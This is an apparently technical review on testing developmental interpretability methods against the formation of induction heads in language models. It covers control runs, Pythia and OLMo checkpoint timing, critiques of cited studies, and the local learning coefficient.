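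### Runs in which no induction heads form

Besides using one-layer models, the simplest way to prevent induction heads is to train on very short texts. With contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues found no heads that they could distinguish from chance. The raw scores are misleading, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over four tokens already scores 0.25. The researchers therefore simulated random attention and found that, for these three context lengths, a head would need to score at least 0.72, 0.35 and 0.16 to be distinguished from chance at the 1% level. More than 95% of texts this short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so a model gains almost nothing from induction.

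Runs with a context of 32 tokens are a poor choice for a control. Aoyama and colleagues include them when fitting the law, but elsewhere describe the induction heads at this length as very weak or absent.

Models trained on 16-token texts differ from ordinary models in many other ways, since they never learn anything that needs a longer passage. Aoyama and colleagues made a closer comparison by keeping batch and context size fixed and selecting natural texts by whether they contained a repeated pair. With fewer repetitive texts, the scores rose more slowly and ended lower, but the onset did not shift significantly. When only 30% of the texts contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. Selecting texts this way is a better control for testing a detection method than shortening the context, because the runs differ only in which natural texts they use.

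### How much repetition is enough?

To find the boundary more precisely, Aoyama and colleagues separated two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same text. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four repeats, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

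They generated artificial texts of 64 tokens from the word-pair statistics of real web text, imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each text, and trained 60 models on different combinations. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. At a reliability of 0.1, no model formed induction heads, however often tokens repeated. At a frequency of 0.1, heads formed once the reliability reached 0.3. The fitted boundary is

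$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

This curve marks where the model's best prefix-matching score should reach one half. The required reliability is about 0.2 at a frequency of 0.5 and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01.

These numbers do not transfer to natural text. Aoyama and colleagues measured the same two properties in their web training text, cut into pieces of 64 tokens, and found an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of only 0.07. According to the boundary, models trained on this text should not form induction heads, but they do. One likely reason is that repetition in natural text is very uneven. The standard deviation of reliability across texts is larger than its average, so copying is far more useful in some texts than on average. In the artificial texts, every token has the same repetition rate. The boundary therefore shows which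 properties matter and in which direction, but a tester cannot use it to predict whether a natural dataset will produce the transition.

Aoyama and colleagues also generated texts from nine artificial languages. In three of these, the basic rule for choosing the next token ignored the current one. Models trained on them had low prefix-matching scores even when repetition was very frequent and reliable. With that much repetition, however, some models still completed repeated sequences well, and some of their heads contributed strongly to the correct token. The researchers do not know why, but suggest that another copying mechanism may be responsible. Anyone relying only on the prefix-matching score would treat such a run as a control in which nothing happened, and would mistake a correct detection of the other mechanism for a false alarm.

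### Removing the need to copy

Şahin and colleagues' HAPAX training leaves copyable tokens out of the loss. It raises a similar problem because it removes the abrupt transition but not all prefix matching. They also tried a stricter version that excluded near-copies, such as the same word with and without a leading space. This left out 52.5% of the tokens, and the model's accuracy at copying random sequences ended 89% below the ordinary model's, compared with 66% below for standard HAPAX.

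They suspect that the remaining prefix matching comes partly from previous-token heads, which are useful for other purposes, such as joining pieces of a word. To test this, they took the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head from an ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the untrained version of the same model. The highest prefix-matching score in the later, untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Half of the induction circuit can therefore form without any reward for induction, so detecting previous-token heads in a HAPAX run would be a correct result.

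Another approach is to give the model a built-in copying component. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with 1.7 billion weights and this component had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Models with the component are a weaker control because induction remains, usually concentrated in a single strong head.

### Fixing the location of the heads in advance

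Fittschen and colleagues found a way to know in advance which heads will become induction heads. They trained a model on 100 million words of English, replaced its tokenizer, token vectors and output layer, and trained it on English again with three different seeds. Three of the original model's induction heads reappeared in all three runs, and only one other head passed the threshold in any of them. When they started all three runs from the same random weights instead, twelve different heads passed the threshold, and none did so in more than one run. A list of induction heads from one run therefore can't be used to check a method on another run with a different seed, unless the runs started with the circuit already in place.

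They also built the circuit by hand in a network with random weights, putting the heads in the same positions as in the trained model. Before training, the four induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81. After training on 30 million words, this model predicted text about as well as one that started from the fully trained network, and much better than one that started from random weights.

Researchers could use such runs to check whether a method identifies the right heads. But because the circuit is partly built by hand, success would be less impressive than in an ordinary run. The runs are also imperfect controls for timing. Fittschen and colleagues write that the model recovers the hand-built heads during training, so a method might detect a real readjustment early on.

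### Which part of the circuit causes the delay?

Singh and colleagues used their image-labelling task to find out why the circuit forms suddenly. Their networks first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a long time, then rose quickly to almost 100%. The researchers clamped parts of the network, forcing them to produce the ideal output from the start of training while the rest learned normally.

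They explain the idea with a toy model in which several quantities are useful only in combination. In its simplest form, a model must make the product of three numbers equal to 1, with the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Gradient descent then changes $a$ at a rate of $(1 - abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.01, this rate is about 0.0001, so they barely change for a long time. As they grow, each speeds up the growth of the others, and the loss drops suddenly. Clamping $b$ and $c$ at 1 makes the rate $1 - a$, so $a$ approaches its final value smoothly, with no delay.

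The induction circuit behaved similarly. When Singh and colleagues clamped only the attention of a previous-token head, the loss still fell abruptly. Clamping everything the first layer contributes shortened the drop from about 200,000 training iterations to about 75,000. Learning was smooth when they clamped everything needed to find the right position, so that the network had to learn only how to copy the label. It was nearly smooth when the network had to learn only how to match queries to keys. They conclude that three parts interact to produce the transition: the previous-token step in the first layer, the matching step in the second, and the copying step.

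The network took longer to learn matching when the data had more image classes, and longer to learn copying when it had more labels. Each change slowed only one of the two parts, but either was enough to delay the whole circuit. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. Aoyama and colleagues' law cannot account for such an effect because all their natural-text models used the same vocabulary.

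These results mean that behaviour can change abruptly without an equally abrupt change in every part of the circuit. A detection method that tracks one component could reasonably date the transition differently from one that tracks the loss.

### Which part forms first?

Theoretical studies give conflicting answers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyses a task in which the model sees $N$ pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and must give its label. Of the 19 numbers that describe the study's simplified two-layer transformer, these three form the induction head:

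- $\alpha$ controls how strongly each label attends to its own item in the first layer.
- $\beta$ controls how strongly the final item attends to the matching label in the second layer.
- $\gamma$ controls how strongly the output layer passes on what the second layer retrieved.

If only these three can change and all start at zero, $\gamma$ always passes one half first, followed by $\beta$ and then $\alpha$. Attention is spread evenly at the start, so the second layer retrieves an average of the whole context. This average contains a little of the correct label, so passing it on through the output layer lowers the loss. Once the output layer does this, the loss also falls as the second layer attends more to the right label, which it can begin to do because each label position already contains a weak trace of its item. Sharpening that trace in the first layer then lowers the loss steeply,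 and $\alpha$ grows quickly. The time to reach $\gamma = \tfrac12$ grows in proportion to $N$, while the times for the other two grow in proportion to $N^2$.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, proved that the parts of their model learn in a different order when each token in a sequence depends on several earlier ones. The feed-forward block between the attention layers first learns which earlier tokens matter. Each head in the first attention layer then settles on one of those tokens, and the second attention layer strengthens last. In the other proof, the two attention layers learn in the reverse order. The proofs concern different tasks and architectures, so they do not contradict each other, but neither order can serve as ground truth for a language model.

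A single layer can also form in several stages. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) studied one-layer models that had to copy from several groups of earlier positions. All the heads first learned to attend to the most informative group. Later, one head moved to the next group while the others compensated. With less training data, the models completed fewer of these stages. The task does not require induction heads, but the results show that heads can change roles after a pattern first appears, so a method that reports more than one change is not necessarily wrong.

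### What changes on natural text

Results from artificial tasks and natural text differ most clearly on the effect of context length. In the item-label task, the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the number of pairs. In the language models of Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads began to form after fewer training steps when contexts were longer. They explain that a longer context speeds up formation because the model learns from more tokens per step and sees more repeated pairs, but slows it down because the model has to find the right earlier token among more candidates. In the item-label task, the model predicts only one label per sequence, so a longer sequence makes the search harder without giving the model more predictions to learn from.

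Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the third effect may also become dominant in language models once the context is long enough, in which case their law would predict onset too early. In their own runs with a batch size of 16, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the steps before onset by only about 11%, whereas the law predicts 35%. This is consistent with their explanation, which they regard as plausible but unproven.

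In the item-label task, attending to the preceding item is useful only for finding the right label. Previous-token heads have other uses on natural text, so they may form earlier there than the proof predicts.

Finally, the artificial tasks are a weak test of whether a method can tell the induction transition from other changes, because a network trained to do little except copy labels undergoes few other changes. A language model also learns word frequencies, common phrases and grammar over the same period, and a method can wrongly identify any of these changes as the formation of the induction circuit.

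## What released checkpoints show

Most researchers who test a developmental method on language models use checkpoints that another group saved, so they can date the induction transition only as finely as that group's saving schedule allows. In several public series, the first checkpoint comes after the transition has begun. Pythia is the main exception, but even there the onset falls between two checkpoints.

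### Which series include the transition

Pythia is a suite of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, which the research group EleutherAI trained on a collection of English documents called the Pile. Each run has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) describe this schedule in *PolyPythias* and add nine runs at each of the five smallest sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. The new runs kept the settings and the schedule but had different starting weights and a different data order, so each of these sizes now has ten runs.

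Ai2, the research institute that develops the OLMo models, publishes its training data and code along with its models. According to its *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), there is a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) used this model and the related OLMoE, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Xu found no OLMo checkpoint earlier than step 1,000 and no OLMoE checkpoint earlier than step 5,000.

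The first released checkpoints of OLMo 1B and OLMoE both come too late to show the onset of induction heads. OLMo 1B trained on 3,048 billion tokens in 1,454,000 steps, so each step processed about 2.1 million tokens, or 512 texts of 4,096 tokens. For that batch size and text length, the law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted puts the onset near step 330. OLMoE's first checkpoint comes after about 21 billion tokens, and Xu found several induction heads already present in it.

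A newer release starts early enough, but its checkpoints are still far apart. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* describes checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 37,000. If this model has the same batch and context size as the older one, the onset falls between steps 0 and 1,000. For OLMo 2 models generally, Ai2 offers checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps.

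| Series | Earliest checkpoints | Later spacing | Likely onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythias | steps 0, 1, 2, 4 … 512 | 1,000 steps | between steps 256 and 512 |
| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | step 1,000 | 1,000 steps | before the first checkpoint |
| OLMoE | step 5,000 | 5,000 steps or more in the checkpoints Xu used | before the first checkpoint |
| OLMo 2 1B, early training | step 0 | 1,000 steps | between steps 0 and 1,000 |

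BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, may also be useful. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used a checkpoint of it from 550 million tokens into training, but their next was at 6 billion.

Some methods cannot use the early Pythia checkpoints because they need several consecutive, evenly spaced checkpoints. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) studies how well recent weight changes predict the next ones. Its Pythia measurements start at step 7,000, long after induction heads have formed.

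### Dating the transition in Pythia

Every Pythia run uses batches of 1,024 texts, each 2,048 tokens long, so one step covers about 2.1 million tokens. The law gives

$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times 1024^{0.63} \times 2048^{0.38} \approx 574{,}000 \times 78.8 \times 18.1 \approx 0.82 \text{ billion tokens}$$

or about 390 steps. The nearest checkpoints are step 256, at 0.54 billion tokens, and step 512, at 1.07 billion. The law was off by about a third in some of the runs that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves. An error of that size would put the onset anywhere from step 260 to step 520, which is almost exactly the gap between the two checkpoints.

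This calculation is not an independent prediction, because Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law partly to six Pythia models. But direct measurements agree with it. In Pythia-1B, Xu compared each head's attention to the token that an induction head should find with its attention to other positions. For the head that ended up strongest, the ratio was 0.2 at step 256 and 3.9 at step 512. At step 1,000, the highest ratio of any head was 125. So the rise starts around step 512 or a little before, and at least one head is strongly developed by step 1,000.

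Other studies find that induction heads form later. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that they emerged soon after 2 billion tokens (about step 1,000) in most Pythia models. The study summed induction scores over all the heads a task relied on, and such a sum keeps rising after the first head starts to form.

A tester can therefore check only whether a method picks the right gap between checkpoints. If two measurements change between steps 256 and 512, nobody can tell which changed first. A method that tracks the onset should pick this gap, while one that responds to the fastest growth could reasonably pick the next one, from 512 to 1,000. The tester should decide which answer to accept before seeing the result. There are six gaps between steps 64 and 3,000, so a random guess among them would pass one time in three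 if either answer were accepted.

Testing more Pythia runs doesn't solve this problem. They all have the same batch and context size, so the transition comes at nearly the same step in each. A method that always returned step 512 would be right in all fifty runs of the five smallest sizes. These runs can still show that a method dates the transition inconsistently, as some changepoint tests do across model sizes.

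Filling the gap would take little compute, because the first 1,000 steps are 0.7% of a full run. Van der Wal and colleagues released each seed's data already tokenized and in training order, so a researcher could rerun only those first steps and save a checkpoint every ten steps.

### What the extra seeds add

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used the extra seeds to study previous-token heads, the other half of the induction circuit. Trott ran models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, on ordinary stories and measured how much each head attended to the preceding token. In nearly every run, the strongest head began to specialise at around step 1,000. A curve fitted to all the runs placed the onset between steps 512 and 2,000. In larger models, attention to the preceding token began to rise slightly earlier, rose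 faster and peaked higher.

The curves correlate at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same checkpoint will correlate strongly, so these numbers are less impressive than they look. Still, because the seeds saw different texts at each step, the agreement makes it unlikely that one unusual batch triggers the formation of previous-token heads. Olsson and colleagues could not fully exclude that possibility for the transition as a whole.

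These dates can't establish whether previous-token heads or induction heads formed first, because the studies define onset differently and the checkpoints are a factor of two apart. The dates put previous-token heads slightly after the onset of induction heads, although induction heads depend on them.

The position of the previous-token heads varied more than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. A tester therefore has to identify these heads again for every seed, as with induction heads.

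Van der Wal and colleagues link step 1,000 to induction by comparing it with the timing that Olsson and colleagues reported, and did not measure induction heads in their own runs. They also applied a developmental method called a training map to all fifty runs. It summarises each checkpoint by statistics of the weights, such as their norm and variance. A hidden Markov model then assigns each checkpoint to one of five states, assuming that a run moves between a few states, each with typical values of these statistics. A move from one state to the next is a stage boundary.

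| Model size (weights) | Average step of the first stage boundary |
|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 |
| 410 million | 18,000 |

All these averages are later than the onset of the induction transition, most of them by thousands of steps, so the method failed to detect it. Even with two unstable runs left out, the average for the largest size has a standard deviation of 22,600 steps. One likely reason for the failure is that only 12 of the 154 checkpoints fall at or before step 1,000, so describing that period in detail would do little to improve the fit of a five-state model. The researchers also standardised the statistics across seeds. If they did so separately at each checkpoint, as their description suggests, they removed much of what the ten seeds had in common, including any change that happened at the same step in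 every run.

The training maps did identify the two unstable runs, in which the loss spiked. Both runs entered one state too early and later returned to an earlier one, which no stable run did. The method can therefore detect something real about training without being useful for determining when a circuit forms. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that early boundaries may be too similar across seeds to reveal a link with circuits, and they suggest experiments that intervene in training.

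### Searching for induction heads in three models

Xu's study covers Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about a billion of its 7 billion weights for each token. The test texts were 256 tokens long. Each contained a random pair A B surrounded by random filler and ended with A again, so an induction head at the last position should attend to B. Xu divided each head's attention to B by its typical attention to the other positions and called the ratio selectivity. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it scored at least 50, which means roughly a sixth or more of its attention goes to B.

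Xu calculated the same ratio for five other targets: the preceding token, the earlier copy of the current token, the first token of the text, the current token, and nearby tokens. Many heads in trained models attend so strongly to the first token that this hides whatever else they do. Xu therefore counted every head that passed the induction threshold, even if it scored higher on another target.

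Like the prefix-matching score, selectivity measures only attention, so it does not show whether a head raises the probability of B. The threshold of 50 is also somewhat arbitrary. To see what scores arise by chance, Xu repeated the measurement in Pythia-1B with a random position in place of B. At each of five checkpoints, 99% of these chance scores were below about 2, although the largest was above 50 at four of them. In the original measurement, 20 heads scored above the 99% level at step 1,000, and between 33 and 43 did at later checkpoints. Only a handful of these heads scored above 50.

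This noise check also exposes a mistake in the main timeline. The timeline's Pythia checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 3,000, and Xu dates the appearance of induction heads to step 3,000, at about 6 billion tokens. But the noise check gave a score of 125 at step 1,000, so at least one head had passed the threshold by 2.1 billion tokens, about a third of the stated figure. Xu writes that finer checkpoints would be needed to separate events in this stretch, but Pythia has checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and Xu had already used the first.

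The dates for the other two models have similar problems. The 20 billion tokens given for OLMoE is the position of its first checkpoint, so the heads could have formed at any time before that. For OLMo, Xu reports three heads above the threshold at 23 billion tokens, no heads dropping out afterwards, and a final circuit of three heads, one of which joined only at the last checkpoint. These statements cannot all be true. The conclusion that induction circuits reach their final size within 6 to 25 billion tokens in all three models mostly reflects which checkpoints Xu examined.

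Some smaller errors don't affect the date of the transition. Multiplying steps by batch size gives 16.8 million tokens at step 8 and 134 million at step 64, but Xu's list of checkpoints gives half those numbers. The paper also describes 30 checkpoints, but the list contains 26.

### Does the participation ratio change first?

Xu claims that a simple statistic, the participation ratio, rises before a head becomes selective. If so, researchers could use it to predict that a circuit will form without knowing what the circuit does.

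The participation ratio measures how varied a head's output is. Xu ran 2,000 test texts, recorded the head's output at the last token of each, and stacked these vectors into a matrix. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix show how much of the output lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Xu then computes

$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

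The result is $k$ if the output is spread equally over $k$ directions, and 1 if all of it lies along one direction.

Xu's formula differs from the standard one, which is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ in this notation and is used by Song, Li and colleagues (2026) in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. The two formulas agree when the total is spread equally across directions but can otherwise differ widely. If half of the total lies along one direction and the other half is spread equally over 50 more, Xu's formula gives about 14 and the standard one gives about 4. Song and colleagues also subtract the average vector first, a step that Xu does not describe. Values from the two papers therefore can't be compared.

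Xu follows in detail the Pythia-1B head that is the strongest induction head at the end of training. The training steps below are Xu's token counts divided by the batch size.

| Step | Billion tokens | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 512 | 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 143,000 | 299.9 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

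The participation ratio rises tenfold by step 256, when the head attends to B less than it would by chance. Xu compares that step with the checkpoint at 6.3 billion tokens and reports a lead of about a factor of twelve in tokens. Most of this lead comes from the missing checkpoints. If this head was the one that scored 125 at step 1,000, or developed at the same time, the lead is at most about a factor of four. If a score clearly above noise is enough to count as an induction head, this head qualifies at step 512, one checkpoint after the participation ratio rose.

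The head's output seems to become more varied before the head shows any induction. The ratio then halves by step 512, when induction first becomes visible, and rises again later. A method that flagged the first big jump would place the transition between steps 64 and 256, before the predicted onset. Output can become more varied for many reasons, so the jump could be an early stage of the induction head, or the head could briefly have been doing something else.

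Xu reports the same pattern for all ten final induction heads in the three models. But some of the OLMoE heads had already passed the threshold at the first available checkpoint, so the checkpoints cannot show whether their participation ratio rose earlier. The false-alarm rate also cannot be measured by starting from heads known to become induction heads. A proper test would take every head whose participation ratio rises and count how many later join the circuit.

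Xu's results suggest that this count would be low. When Xu ranks heads by their participation ratio over all of training, general-purpose heads in the first two layers and heads that attend to the first token score higher than the induction heads. Xu concludes that the ratio indicates specialised computation in general and that a separate test is needed to identify its type. The ratio may follow induction more closely than this ranking suggests, since it falls along with selectivity in heads that later lose their induction pattern.

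### Attention sinks form later

An attention sink is a head that puts most of its attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Xu counts a head as a sink if its selectivity for the first token is at least 30. By the end of training, sinks make up 58% of the heads in Pythia-1B, 81% in OLMo and 76% in OLMoE.

Most of the sinks in OLMo appear in one burst, increasing from 7% of the heads at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, the next checkpoint that Xu examined. The increase is more gradual in the other two models. In all three models, a head that becomes a sink remains one.

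According to Xu, sinks form 10 to 20 times later than induction heads in OLMo and OLMoE. Xu dates induction heads from when three heads pass the induction threshold, and sinks from when half of all heads are sinks. The timing of the first sinks is much less certain. OLMoE already has some at its first checkpoint, alongside induction heads. In Pythia, they appear between steps 512 and 3,000. For OLMo, the text puts the first sink at 10 billion tokens, but the counts show none up to 52 billion. The evidence supports the claim that sinks spread through the network late, but it doesn't show that the first sinks come after the first induction heads.

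Xu says that OLMo and OLMoE were both trained on DCLM, a collection of web text, and attributes the different shapes of their sink curves to architecture. But Ai2 states that OLMo 1B was trained on a different collection, Dolma, and Bayazit and colleagues also treat Dolma as its training data. The two models therefore differ in training data as well as architecture, and the comparison between Pythia and OLMo does not show an effect of DCLM.

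The burst in OLMo could still serve as a second test event. It comes hundreds of times later in training than the predicted onset of induction, involves most of the heads in the model, and is easy to measure. A change detected there is probably not a false positive.

### The heads change after the transition

Xu compared the heads that first passed the induction threshold with those that passed it at the end of training. The two groups shared only about a third of their combined heads, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.33 for Pythia-1B and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE.

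The groups of heads are very small, and the same overlap can arise in different ways. In Pythia, the figures are consistent with five heads at the start and three at the end, with two in common, which is an overlap of two out of six, or a third. That would mean three early heads dropped out and only one was added. OLMo also has an overlap of a third, but no head dropped out, and the group grew from one head to three. Only in Pythia and OLMoE did some heads replace others.

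Individual heads change substantially. The selectivity of OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1. One Pythia head that was absent from the early circuit ended with a selectivity of 113.

Xu then removed the heads that had dropped out to see whether they still mattered. In Pythia, removing all three lowered accuracy on the test texts by 10.2 percentage points at step 3,000 and made no real difference at the end of training. All three had become attention sinks. One of the OLMoE heads that dropped out had also become a sink, and removing it had little effect.

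Removing a different OLMoE head at the end of training still lowered performance by 3.1 points, even though its selectivity had fallen from 156 to 1. The head had switched to attending to the earlier copy of the current token. Another head attended to the earlier copy at every checkpoint and never showed any induction pattern. Removing that one lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for removing random heads in the same layer.

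Xu treats finding the earlier copy as a step in the induction circuit. This step fits the second mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2, though it is not part of the standard circuit. If OLMoE uses this mechanism, a search based on induction attention alone will miss half of the circuit.

The accuracy figures don't fit Xu's claim that the ability to do induction stays stable while the heads change. Removing heads at step 3,000 lowered Pythia's accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, so its accuracy must have been at least 10.2%. By the end of training, the models completed only about 4–5% of the test texts correctly, so induction became much weaker on this test. Because final accuracy is so low, a difference of a few points can depend on which random heads serve as the comparison, which is why Xu used four to eight random sets.

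Tigges and colleagues provide better evidence for a stable function. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights on four simple tasks. At each checkpoint they searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. In the task they examined most closely, a sentence introduces two people and says one of them gave something to someone, and the model must name the other person.

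In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the correct name after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. In another task, a head that continues ordered series, such as days of the week, weakened late in training while a different head took over. Performance on both tasks stayed roughly the same throughout.

To find out whether the method of solving the name task had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the model did it at the end of training. There are three stages:

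1. Induction heads and heads that detect duplicates notice that one name has occurred twice.
2. A second group of heads uses this information to direct attention away from the repeated name.
3. A third group copies the remaining name, while others lower the probability of the repeated one.

They looked for the heads that filled these roles at each earlier checkpoint. They disrupted the heads in one role and compared the effect with that of disrupting every head that could influence the same stage. The chosen heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70% in the last stage. These shares did not change abruptly when individual heads swapped roles.

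This is good evidence that a model can keep using the same procedure after the heads that carry it out change, but it covers only one task. The researchers identified the roles at the end of training and tested only checkpoints at which all of them were filled, so they could have missed a different procedure that the model used earlier.

When a method names heads, the tester needs to measure the heads again at the checkpoint where the method reports a change, because the set of induction heads changes during training. In OLMoE, a tester who relied on a list from the final checkpoint would wrongly penalise a method for naming the two strongest heads of the early circuit. A method that detects heads swapping roles later in training is also correct, even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

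### Other changes in the same window

In Pythia, the induction transition happens while much else is changing. Bayazit and colleagues tested Pythia-1B on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" rather than "has" after a plural noun. Accuracy rose from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. The vectors in the middle layer also changed markedly over this period, which includes the whole early rise of induction heads.

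Induction is unlikely to explain the improvement. The test sentences are short and seldom repeat a pair of words, so an induction head would usually have nothing to copy. A method that reports a change at step 1,000 could be detecting a change in grammar, in induction or in both.

Bayazit and colleagues studied the change with a crosscoder, a tool that describes several checkpoints in terms of one shared list of features. For the same token, each checkpoint $c$ produces its own middle-layer vector $x_c$. The crosscoder combines these vectors into one list of feature strengths $f$ and then reconstructs each vector from the list:

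$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\, x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_c$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so only a few of the 16,384 features are active on any one token. Because all the checkpoints use the same list of features, researchers can ask when each one became important. Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much removing each feature would weaken the preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total.

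One feature in Pythia-1B responds to the word piece "-ans". Its shares are 0.53 at 1 billion tokens, 0.33 at 4 billion and 0.15 at 286 billion, so it matters most early on. Another feature, which responds to plural nouns for people, has shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at the same checkpoints. In general, the model shifts from features for particular word pieces to features for grammatical categories. To check the shares, the researchers removed important features one at a time and compared the actual effects at two checkpoints. For the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the rank correlation with the estimated shares was above 0.93 on all four agreement tests.

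A crosscoder shows what differs between checkpoints that someone has already chosen. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints where accuracy and the middle-layer vectors had visibly changed, so their study doesn't test whether the method could find a transition by itself. They also didn't look for induction features. The same procedure could look for them using a task of completing repeated random sequences and checkpoints from steps 256, 512 and 1,000.

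Pythia-1.4B shows an even closer coincidence. Song and colleagues measured how far apart the vectors of different documents lie and in how many directions the vectors within a document vary. Trained models of several kinds end up in the same region on these two measures, while most untrained ones drift away from it. Almost none of the measurements from the model's later layers fell in this region at step 256, but the vast majority did by step 512. The law places the onset of induction between the same two steps. Song and colleagues compare their result with the formation of induction heads but did not measure heads, so it is unknown whether the two changes are related.

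The following changes all fall within the first 3,000 steps of Pythia training.

| Change | Model size (weights) | Steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry of token vectors | 1.4 billion | 256–512 | Song and colleagues |
| Gender agreement between words | 14–410 million | 100–1,000 | van der Wal and colleagues |
| Previous-token heads | 14–410 million | 512–2,000 | Trott |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1 billion | 64–2,000 | Bayazit and colleagues |
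| First attention sinks | 1 billion | 512–3,000 | Xu |
| Learning rate reaches its peak | 14–410 million | about 2,000 | van der Wal and colleagues |

The learning-rate schedule can also affect methods for detecting transitions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much the representation of grammatical and other linguistic information changed from one checkpoint to the next. The change roughly followed the learning rate, peaking near step 2,000. A method based on how fast the weights or activations change could report a transition there simply because the weight updates are largest.

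A correct date in Pythia is therefore weak evidence that a method has detected induction. The method also has to identify the right heads, or give a different result in a run where induction is missing. The released series include no such run, because all their models have several layers and were trained on long texts. The Pythia runs also don't separate the events in time, because they share the same batch size, context size and learning-rate warm-up. New runs with other settings might separate them. According to the law of Aoyama and colleagues, a larger batch delays the onset of induction, measured in tokens, but it is not known whether subject–verb agreement would shift by the same amount.

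## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

One of the main developmental methods that researchers have tested on the induction transition tracks the local learning coefficient (LLC) across checkpoints. The LLC describes the loss landscape (the loss as a function of all the model's weights) near the current weights. If two checkpoints have the same loss, but many small weight changes barely affect it at the first while nearly all of them increase it at the second, the first has the lower LLC. A new circuit changes which weights matter, so its formation might be detectable in the LLC even if researchers don't know what circuit to look for.

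### How the volume of low-loss weights shrinks

Suppose the weights are at a local minimum $w^*$ of the loss $L$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by at most $\epsilon$. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent $\lambda$ in

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\big)^{m-1} \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0$$

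where $c$ is a constant and $m$, the multiplicity, is a positive integer that usually matters much less. The formula comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same predictions.

With a single weight and the loss $w^2$, the excess loss stays below $\epsilon$ for weights between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. That interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With the loss $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. At $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the interval has length 0.02 for $w^2$ and 0.2 for the flatter loss $w^4$.

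In a regular model, different weights always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction. With $d$ weights, the low-loss region is then an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$, and one that changes the loss in proportion to $w^4$ adds 1/4. The LLC therefore resembles half the number of weights that affect the loss. For a handwritten-digit classifier with 1.9 million weights, Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC at about 1,000, whereas $d/2$ is about 930,000.

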